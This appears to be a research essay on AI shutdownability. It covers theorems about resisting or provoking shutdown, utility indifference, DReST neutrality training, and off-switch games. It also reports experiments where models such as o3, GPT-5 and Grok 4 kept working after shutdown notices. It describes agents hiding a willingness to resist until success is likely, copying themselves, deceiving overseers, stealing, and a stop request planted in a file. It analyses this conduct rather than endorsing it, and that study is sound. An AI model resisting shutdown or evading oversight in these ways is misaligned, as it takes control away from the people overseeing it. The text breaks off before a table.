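Another objection to provoking shutdown is that it makes an agent less useful. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, call an agent that seeks its own shutdown "fairly safe" but not very useful, because it will switch itself off when it should be working. This is true but doesn't justify a separate ban, because an agent that quits as soon as someone starts it already breaks Thornley's third condition and the fifth requirement of Soares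 and colleagues. Lost work also becomes a safety problem when people depend on it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system running an electricity network, where a sudden switch-off could be dangerous.

The mathematics is symmetric between resisting shutdown and provoking it. In the model of Soares and colleagues, both failures come from unequal payoffs. Thornley's Third Theorem, which concerns patient agents (those that will sometimes accept less now for more later), has the same symmetry.

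Let ⟨6, 5⟩ be a run in which an agent scores 6 at the first step and 5 at the second, and ⟨6, stop⟩ a run in which it scores 6 at the first step and someone then shuts it down. A sufficiently patient agent could prefer ⟨5, 8⟩ to ⟨6, 5⟩, and ⟨6, 5⟩ to ⟨7, 2⟩. If this agent prefers ⟨6, 5⟩ to ⟨6, stop⟩, it must also prefer ⟨5, 8⟩ to ⟨6, stop⟩, so it would give up a point at the first step to avoid being shut down. If it instead prefers ⟨6, stop⟩ to ⟨6, 5⟩, it must also prefer ⟨6, stop⟩ to ⟨7, 2⟩, so it would give up a point at the first step to be shut down.

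A two-sided requirement is convenient because a method that removes the agent's preference about the shutdown button removes the incentives both to resist shutdown and to provoke it. This symmetry is no reason to think that the two failures are equally bad. The theorems describe what an agent will do given its preferences, but they don't measure the harm to anyone else.

A designer who only had to prevent resistance could set the reward for shutdown so high that the agent would never want to avoid it. Banning provocation as well rules out this easy solution, because such a high reward would give the agent a reason to provoke shutdown. Whether that failure is better or worse than resistance depends on how each affects people.

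### Permitting an agent to encourage shutdown

Thorstad rewrites Thornley's three conditions and drops the ban on causing a press. On his version, an agent must:

- shut down in specified circumstances when someone asks it to;
- not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances;
- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

He also replaces the button with any request to shut down. He drops the ban on encouraging shutdown because doing so may not be a fault in an agent that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He focuses on this case because he is examining the argument that AI could destroy humanity and that people couldn't switch it off in time. If an agent about to cause such a disaster gets itself shut down, humanity survives, however the agent did it.

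A ban on causing shutdown would be out of place in an argument that catastrophe is hard to prevent. A critic making that argument has to show that agents will resist shutdown, and an agent that is too eager to stop doesn't help the case. By Thornley's theorem, agents with a preference will either prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, and on Thorstad's version only preventing it is a problem.

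As a general specification for an agent, the shorter list permits more behavior. Thorstad's reason supports an exception for emergencies, but it doesn't support letting an agent forge a fault report when there is no emergency. Only the condition about competence might rule this out. An agent could also mistake a harmless task for a catastrophe and, if it is free to use any means to get itself stopped, do damage that a two-sided requirement would have forbidden.

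Gunter and colleagues go further than Thorstad by counting an agent as safe if it ends up in a state it can't leave, such as shutdown, even if it resists for a while or improperly influences the decision along the way. They prove that, under certain conditions, agents with close to the best possible policy will still shut down at about the same time if their environment changes slightly. The proof has to exclude cases where an agent can enter a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can later leave. They call this "playing dead". If such a state is available, an arbitrarily small change can turn a safe agent into an unsafe one, so a definition that accepts any route to shutdown needs a reliable way to tell real shutdowns from imitations.

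### Requiring an agent to help people stop it

Under the requirements of Soares and colleagues, an agent can obey the shutdown button perfectly and still do harm if nobody realises that they should press it. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the requirements for a single round and still be harmful on average, and that an agent can break them and still be beneficial on average.

Carey and Everitt try to close the gap with a definition they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

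- **Obedience.** If a person asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This has to hold even for a request that the person would not in fact have made.
- **Vigilance.** With probability 1, the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility for them than shutting down, given the information they have. The agent has to ensure this.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the person, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

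The third condition forbids an agent from making itself indispensable. Without this condition, an agent could make its own shutdown disastrous, and then even a perfectly vigilant person would have no reason to request it.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. If continuing is worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the agent does at least as well overall as it would by always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth at least 0.

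Because of the phrase "given the information they have", an agent can meet the definition even with a poorly informed user, though it is much more useful to a well-informed one. Suppose continuing a conversation with a chatbot is worth 4 to the user half the time and −6 the other half, while stopping is worth 0. For a user who can't tell which case they are in, continuing is worth −1 on average, so if they are vigilant they always ask the chatbot to stop and get 0. A vigilant user who can tell asks it to stop only in the bad half and gets 2 on average.

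An agent that meets Carey and Everitt's definition may have to raise the chance of its own shutdown. If its user hasn't noticed that the conversation is doing harm, the agent violates the definition unless it leads the user to ask it to stop. Under Thornley's wording, doing so seems to count as trying to cause a press of the shutdown button.

The definition protects a person's ability to get a needed stop, but it sets no upper limit on stop requests. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent whose user always switches it off can satisfy all three conditions. The definition also doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt concede that an agent might manipulate its user into being vigilant, provided that it does enough good elsewhere to offset the harm. A chatbot could frighten people with invented risks and still pass if it was valuable enough in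 other ways.

Carey and Everitt defend this focus on effects on the grounds that effects are easier to test than intentions. A tester can check whether the user asked for shutdown at the right times without looking inside the agent. But the tester must know which times were right, and that depends on what is really good for the user. They admit that this is a serious difficulty, since designers who could specify what is good for the user precisely could build an agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

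They also consider a looser definition, shutdown alignment, under which the agent must stop whenever the person's information makes stopping the better option, whether or not the person asks. The manipulative chatbot described earlier meets this definition. It would be useful where nobody can supervise the agent constantly, but it lets the agent's judgment replace the person's.

### An agent that prefers to ask

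An agent can also have a positive reason to leave the decision with people. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Off-Switch Game, a robot has three options: act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and defer to the human, who then allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the proposed action would be worth either 10 or −20 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows which it is will allow the action in the good case and stop the robot in the bad one. The robot's expected payoffs depend on how likely it thinks the good case is:

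| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 per cent | −2 | 0 | 6 |

Without the option of deferring, the more confident robot would act and the less confident one would switch itself off. When they can defer, both leave the choice to the human, because they then gain if the action is good and avoid the loss if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

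This robot isn't neutral about its button in the way the two-sided definitions suggest. At 80 per cent confidence, it would give up to 4 points to keep the human in charge. What switches it off also matters. A press by the human is useful to the robot because it shows that the action would have done harm, whereas a lightning strike that disabled it would give it no information about the action. If the robot thought presses were random, it would have no reason to wait for one.

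Whether the robot defers therefore depends on how well the human chooses. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or harmful. At 80 per cent confidence, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot bypasses the human once *e* exceeds one third. At 60 per cent, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it switches itself off once *e* exceeds about 43 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a more realistic model, where the human is more likely to err when little is at stake. A robot that doubts the human's judgment acts alone if it expects the action to do good and shuts itself down if it expects harm.

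Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little doubt about a user's answer can be enough to make acting without asking the better choice. A digital assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve 90 per cent of the time, with an average benefit of 45, so asking is worth 40.5, only half a point more. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability *ε*, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. Booking without asking is then better on average once *ε* passes about 1.2 per cent.

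The figure is this low because Rob is already confident. If the possible values ranged from −40 to 60, booking would be worth 10, and asking would be worth 18 if the answers were reliable. Rob would then still ask until nearly a third of the answers were misleading. So the more convinced an agent is that it is right, the less likely it is to ask, even when it is wrong.

Neth's example concerns an agent that goes ahead, but the same arithmetic applies to one that gives up. If Rob thought the hotel was worth anything from −90 to 10, booking would be worth −40, doing nothing 0, and asking 0.5 − 41*ε*. If *ε* exceeded the same 1.2 per cent, Rob would do nothing without consulting Alice, which in the game means switching itself off. Misleading answers can therefore bring back either failure, depending on whether the agent starts out optimistic or pessimistic.

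One reply is that an agent shouldn't defer to someone who may well be wrong, such as the toddler in the self-driving car. Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers wanted a deferential agent because they couldn't specify what people value, and specifying sensible initial beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard. Neth also worries about higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to carry out a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent confident enough in the plan might go ahead without asking.

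Neth also objects that an agent might not want to learn what people prefer. Agents that give extra weight to the worst possible outcome sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. An agent that isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly can also have good reason to turn down free information. Exact revision is too hard to compute in general, so a real agent would have reason to be uncertain.

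An agent that knows things the human doesn't may not defer, even if the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds private information to the model, and the best joint strategy then sometimes has the agent avoid shutdown. Letting the human and the agent exchange a limited number of messages can make the agent defer less often, although the two do at least as well overall. Nayebi's scoring system is meant to prevent this by rewarding the agent for waiting regardless of what it knows. It secures deference by rule, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped that deference would follow from the agent wanting to help.

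### Guidance for developers

Practical guidance concentrates on resistance to shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a principle of interruptibility, which means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent "cannot tamper with these mechanisms". The principle has no separate clause on an agent that causes its own interruption. Triggering the stop mechanism without permission might count as tampering, but misbehaving until an operator stepped in would not.

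The accompanying advice is to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning process, as a privilege of the surrounding system. That should make it harder for the agent to disable the mechanism or trigger it directly. Under the same advice, companies that deploy an agent should set thresholds for intervening and respond in proportion to how serious the anomaly is. An agent that wanted to stop and knew the thresholds could still get itself shut down by crossing one.

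## Making an agent neutral about shutdown, and what that costs

A neutral agent would have no reason to trigger an intervention or to evade one. The simplest method, from the three-timestep model, sets the payoff for shutting down equal to the best task score available if the shutdown button isn't pressed. But that payoff is fixed in advance, while the agent's prospects can change. Soares and colleagues point out that an initially indifferent agent may win the lottery, which gives it more to gain from carrying on and so a reason to resist shutdown. If it suffers a loss instead, shutdown becomes the better option and the agent has a reason to provoke it.

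### A payoff that moves with the agent's prospects

Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the shutdown payoff for every action the agent might take. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, an agent whose button someone presses after action *a* receives its ordinary shutdown score plus a correction:

*f*(*a*) = expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

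The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved without the button press, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press. The second is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to receive for shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

Suppose that without a press the default action is worth 10 and a tampering action is worth 9, and that shutting down scores 3. After the default action the correction is 10 − 3 = 7, so a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. After the tampering action the correction is 6, so a press is worth 9, again the same as no press. The default action is therefore worth 10 and the tampering action 9, however likely a press is. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will not give up any task score to raise or lower the chance of a press. The agent still shuts down when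 the button is pressed, because the correction depends only on the first action and doesn't change the ranking of later actions.

The agent is neutral because it plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, so it ignores what would happen if someone did. Suppose it runs a building site and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Writing software that halts the machines safely on shutdown takes a little extra effort, so the task is worth 10 with that software and 10.1 without it. The shutdown score is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep going. With the safe software, the correction is 10, so a press is worth 0 + 10 = 10. Without it, the correction is 1,010.1, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010.1 = 10.1. The correction cancels the thousand-point loss, so the agent leaves out the safe software, and the machines would keep going after a shutdown.

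### The coin and the arm

The second flaw brings back the incentives that the correction was meant to remove. Suppose an agent is about to see the result of a coin toss, and its task function assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. It can just watch, or it can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 10, no press | 10, no press |
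| Coin lands tails | 0, no press | 10, after a press |
| Expected utility | 5 | 10 |

The 10 in the tails row comes from the bonus, which equals the task score the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so that expected score is 10. By arranging to be shut down on tails, the agent gets a utility of 10 however the coin lands.

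The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. For example, an agent could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, commit to pressing its shutdown button if the ticket loses, and value the ticket as if it were certain to win. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its button might instead commit to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that people press the button.

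The same argument in reverse gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. If an existing arm presses the button when the coin lands heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, so leaving the arm in place is worth 0 to the agent. Removing it is worth 5, so the agent removes it. People may also tend to press the button when something happens that the agent counts as very good news, which gives the agent a reason to change those people. This is a serious failure in a safety device, because an agent with a mistaken goal will count its most harmful successes as good news.

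Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid the coin problem by considering what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, without treating the unpressed button as evidence about the coin. The coin would then still be fair with the arm in place, and both options would be worth 5. They leave the details to later work and think the building-site problem is harder. Armstrong's version avoids it, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

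### Neutral on six pairs out of 36

Perhaps a better correction exists. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that the difficulty goes deeper than one formula. It applies to agents with complete preferences, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value. It also assumes that their rankings are consistent and don't depend on what else is on offer. (Utility indifference breaks this last assumption.)

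Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in its operating life, can be short or long, and it can find from 0 to 5 facts. This gives six possible short trajectories, six long ones, and 36 ways to pair a short one with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the trajectories are the same length.

Now suppose the agent finds the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 3 facts equally good. It must then prefer the long one with 4 facts to the short one with 3, and the short one with 3 to the long one with 2. It can find each short trajectory exactly as good as at most one long trajectory, so it can be neutral on at most 6 of the 36 pairs. On the other 30 or more it has a preference about how long it runs, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference when tampering is free. An agent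 that counted only facts would favour the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short one in 15, so it would resist shutdown in some situations and provoke it in others.

Tampering usually takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its task, but the Third Theorem shows why this may not restrain a patient agent. Let ⟨50, 0⟩ be a trajectory in which the agent finds 50 facts at the first step and none at the second. A useful agent should prefer ⟨0, 101⟩ to that. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it spends a fruitless second step before shutdown, ⟨50, 0, stop⟩, or shuts down straight away, ⟨50, stop⟩. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, stop⟩ to ⟨50, stop⟩, so it will give up 50 facts now to delay shutdown and find 101 later.

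Conversely, a patient agent that would rather stop than carry on gives up something now to make sure it stops, like the earlier agent that preferred ⟨6, stop⟩ to ⟨7, 2⟩. Thornley shows that an agent exactly indifferent between stopping and carrying on will give something up to prevent shutdown in some cases and to cause it in others.

Designers could make the agent less patient by giving smaller rewards for later successes. The agent would then give up less in order to tamper, but it would also be worse at anything that takes time. The theorem also gives another reason to share Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering, because a patient agent may be willing to make sacrifices to discover a way of tampering that the training didn't cover.

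### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Both theorems assume complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training agents that lack them. Such an agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. In the fact-finding example, it prefers 5 facts to 4 when both trajectories are short or both are long, but it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix a short trajectory with a long one. Adding a fact to the long trajectory doesn't make the agent prefer it, so neutrality no longer depends on an exact balance between the two. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so this agent reliably picks the better of two trajectories of equal length and picks at random when the lengths differ.

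Thornley disputes that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time. He argues that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Allowing shutdown leaves some chance of a long run and resisting leaves some chance of a short one, so the agent is choosing between two gambles over the same set of lengths. Whether it resists depends on whether it will give something up to change the odds.

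Thornley uses an ice-cream shop to argue that an agent won't give anything up to change the chances of outcomes it has no preference among. A wheel decides which flavour you get, and you have no preference among the flavours. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. You keep your dollar, because you don't prefer the flavour it would make more likely. Thornley proves that if an agent reasons in the same way and has preferences only between trajectories of equal length, it satisfies a condition he calls Neutrality, which means it never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

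His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to stay on for a long time.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

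An ordinary agent maximises the bottom row, so it resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips than resisting does, whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't provoke shutdown, because the effort of getting the button pressed would leave it with fewer paperclips at each length.

The argument works only if tampering leaves the agent worse off at some length of life and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, and discusses the exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the button because the site is convenient, but people can guard against this by having several buttons. A less obvious exception is that surviving an attempt to resist could be evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent might then expect 10 paperclips at the second step of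 a long life, so resisting would look better at that length and the comparison would no longer rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost nothing into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

Neutrality alone doesn't determine what the agent should do when one option is better in a short life and another is better in a long one. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the utilities for each length of life and ignores how its action changes the probability of each length. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. Designers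 can also set how heavily each length counts, so this agent needn't plan as though shutdown will never come, whereas the agent with the correction term does plan that way.

Thornley accepts that his agents can still exploit the coin trick. In his version, an agent always makes $2 in the first two steps. There is then a 50 per cent chance that it reaches a third step and earns nothing more, a 40 per cent chance that someone shuts it down before that step, and a 10 per cent chance that it survives and earns another $3. The agent could build a helper robot in advance to resist shutdown in the profitable case, which would swap the last two probabilities. A life that ends before the third step would still be worth $2, but the average for a longer life would rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, so the agent builds the robot. In other cases, it would arrange its own shutdown in response to bad news.

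The trick works only if the agent commits itself before it sees the coin. After that, resisting would again only use up resources, so the agent won't do it. Thornley therefore expects few problems in practice, since building such a robot also takes resources. This reply is reasonable for an agent working alone with little spare capacity, but weaker for software agents that can write and launch helper programs in seconds. He also expects most helpers to be copies of the original agent, and so neutral themselves, because a capable helper with different preferences would need its own training.

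### Training for neutrality

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues introduced a method for training such preferences, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent runs through the same situation many times, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a run length it chose before. It can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible in that time. The method also divides the reward by the most the agent could have earned at that length, so a long run offers no more reward than a short one.

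Two scores measure the result. If *p*(*l*) is the probability that the agent ends up with a trajectory of length *l*, then

neutrality = −Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*)

usefulness = Σ *p*(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ most coins possible at length *l*)

With two lengths available, the neutrality score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The score measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The Neutrality condition needs a separate test because it concerns whether the agent will give something up to change the odds of each length.

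The simple agents in the 2025 experiments collected coins in small grid worlds and learned to score well on both measures. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks. Their agents also collect coins on a grid, and they shut down after a fixed number of moves unless they step on a tile that delays shutdown. In one world, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, but can reach a coin worth 4 only if it delays shutdown. To score perfectly, the agent must step on the tile half the time and, each time, collect the most valuable coin it can reach before shutdown.

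The researchers trained agents for 100 million moves with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared them with agents rewarded only for coins. In worlds they had not seen, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, far above the comparison agents. They scored 0.74 on usefulness under both algorithms, which was 11 per cent higher than the comparison agents under PPO and 18 per cent higher under A2C. The comparison agents had done better in the training worlds, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from learning those worlds too narrowly.

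They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one good and one bad option at each length. The first three rows of the table come from 500 new prompts of the same kind.

The last two rows come from a harder test with another 500 prompts that the models had not been trained on. In this test, a model could give up some of its score to make a longer trajectory more likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, as in the paperclip example, so a model that satisfied Neutrality would never do it.

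| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a long trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

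As Thornley's argument predicts, the training carried over to a kind of choice it hadn't covered, but only in part. If the models always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never give something up to delay shutdown. If they picked answers according to their probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen would still do so about 30 per cent of the time and Llama 23 per cent. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer, and training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

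On control prompts, Qwen favoured delay when it improved the score at each length, was close to indifferent when delay had no effect on the score, and leaned against delay when it lowered the score. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delay would have improved its score at each length. It seems to have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone" than to Neutrality.

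The harder test also covers only one of the two failures. Models could give something up only to get a longer trajectory, so the results provide a lot of evidence about resistance but don't directly show whether a model would give something up to be shut down sooner. The even split between short and long trajectories is some evidence that it wouldn't, but similar evidence had suggested that models would give something up to delay shutdown less often than they did.

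### The gains a neutral agent forgoes

A safety tax is the usefulness that designers give up to make a system safer, and Thorstad argues that the tax on these agents is high. In the example world, an agent that always steps on the delay tile collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 2 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 3. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If the distant coin is worth 400, the first agent collects 400 and the neutral agent averages 201. Thorstad notes that the absolute loss has no upper limit. With two equally likely lengths, a neutral agent can lose at most half of the total, but with ten, and one large coin at the end of the longest, it could lose nearly nine-tenths.

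He compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Cullen and colleagues agree that their score departs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, which expected coins would capture better. They chose it because an agent that maximised expected coins would have to prefer longer trajectories and so might resist shutdown. They leave it to future experiments to test whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense. They found that DReST added little to the training needed, since within 10 million moves their agents had overtaken the comparison agents in new worlds.

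Thornley's theoretical answer is that the agent chooses randomly between lengths in training. In deployment it faces gambles, and under Neutrality+ it makes long-term investments like the $3 one. It will also protect itself, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't count, so a neutral rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic. This answers the worry that neutral agents drift at random, but one of Thornley's own examples shows that much of Thorstad's objection still stands.

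An agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works, but only 1 per cent if it steals, because people will probably shut down a thief. Working is therefore worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101).

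Thornley denies that this is the tax evader's mistake. The evader would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. The agent is therefore not irrational, but the user would still much rather have the $101. Thornley also argues that any agent that falls short of perfect alignment will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them switch it off. They can then retrain it to count theft as a loss, after which it prefers to work. On this view, designers would need to get neutrality right the first time, but could correct everything else by trial and error.

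That trade-off is good for theft on this scale, but worse when the first offence does irreversible damage. The example also shows a weakness in neutrality as protection against provocation. The agent does not aim to be shut down, yet for one extra dollar it commits an offence that makes its shutdown almost certain. People suffer the harm and have to press the button, just as they would with an agent that stole in order to be stopped.

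### What each half of the requirement costs

The agent misses out on the coins and the $100, both large gains, because it is forbidden to give up anything to run for longer. A one-sided requirement that forbade only resistance in this strict sense would lead to the same losses, so Thorstad's objection does not support permitting provocation.

Forbidding provocation has a different drawback, which is that it rules out the easy solution of making shutdown so attractive that the agent never resists. That solution works with ordinary complete preferences. A fact-finding agent that preferred every short trajectory to every long one would not resist shutdown in any of the 36 pairs, but it would fail a two-sided requirement, which also forbids provocation, on all 36. Such an agent would do no work, though, without obstacles to reaching the shutdown button like those Goldstein and Robinson use.

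Designers can't give an agent ordinary preferences if they want it to neither resist nor provoke shutdown. Thornley suspects that it will be easier to train an agent to be neutral about how long it runs before shutdown than to train it to have good values, because neutrality is a simple condition and anyone can observe how long the agent chose to run. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis still to test.

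## What resisting shutdown costs, and how often AI models do it

Neutral agents are somewhat less useful, and Thorstad argues that designers could better judge whether that loss is worthwhile if they knew how common resistance to shutdown is and where it comes from. Designers also need to know how much damage the resistance does.

### How resistance makes other faults worse

Most faults in an agent do damage only until somebody notices and stops the agent. Suppose a purchasing agent starts ordering parts that its company doesn't need, at a cost of £2,000 a day, and a manager notices after three days. If the agent obeys the shutdown button, the fault costs £6,000. If it blocks the button and the company needs another thirty days to lock it out of every account, the fault costs £66,000. Resistance makes the fault eleven times as expensive, and it could also raise the cost of any other fault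 the agent has.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that classifies losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). Resisting shutdown makes a loss of control more persistent and hinders repairs. For example, Thornley's plan to get neutrality right and correct everything else by trial and error depends on people being able to stop the agent after each error.

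An agent may also hide its willingness to resist. If it tried and failed, its developers would retrain or scrap it, so an agent that can foresee this has a reason to comply until it expects to succeed. Suppose 5 per cent of agents would resist if they could get away with it, and that these agents recognise a test 90 per cent of the time and pass only when they do. The chance that an agent that passes is one of them is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.95), or about 4.5 per cent. This is close to the original 5 per cent, so the developers learn almost nothing from a pass.

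Money and computing power give an agent more ways to resist shutdown, a copy on another server makes shutting down the original almost pointless, and false reports keep people from trying to shut it down. An agent with a reason to resist therefore has a reason to gain resources, copy itself and deceive people long before anyone thinks of stopping it. This does harm even if nobody ever tries to shut the agent down, because people rely on the false reports and pay for computers they don't control.

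Engineers usually learn from a failure and build a better version. If a capable agent successfully resists shutdown, they may not get the chance. If each new version of an agent has the same 2 per cent chance of escaping human control for good, the probability that at least one of fifty versions escapes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Uuk and colleagues add that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them, so monitoring agents after release isn't enough.

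An agent that ignores a stop message is much less dangerous if its operators can still cut it off from outside. Operators could do so in the experiments below, which measure how often models resist but not how much damage a successful attempt would do.

### A task interrupted by a shutdown notice

Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, notified each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

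Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

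Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models might not know which order to follow, since the user had told them both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. As Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared in three models when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. It didn't return when the team told the models they would be wiped and replaced. When the team sent the shutdown request after the models had finished the problems, the models always complied. A model with a strong preference for continuing would probably have resisted then too.

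The three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, so the DeepMind result doesn't cover Grok 4, whose resistance had been the hardest to remove.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future agents will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe:

- The task gave models no opportunity to do significant harm.
- The results come from one study of one task.
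- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the DeepMind team's experiments.

The second reason is weaker now that other researchers have tested different tasks. The fourth shows that operators can prevent resistance they have foreseen if they word their instructions correctly. But they may not think to tell an agent that shutdown outranks its task, and that is when an agent that resists by default is dangerous. Still, Thorstad is right that a maths quiz provides little evidence about catastrophes.

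### Stop requests during programming work

ShutdownMod, the test by Biyani and colleagues, covers newer models and more varied work. The researchers took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections, which were SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They inserted each of six stop requests at ten points in every task or session and tested seven models, for a planned total of 63,000 responses.

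The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. A response counted as non-compliant if the agent postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to continue the task. Averaged over all models and requests, the non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

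Agents could check the request's signature in those runs, but the researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures. In a third test, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. Nobody with authority had sent that request, so the agent should have ignored it. The table gives non-compliance in per cent, except in the last column.

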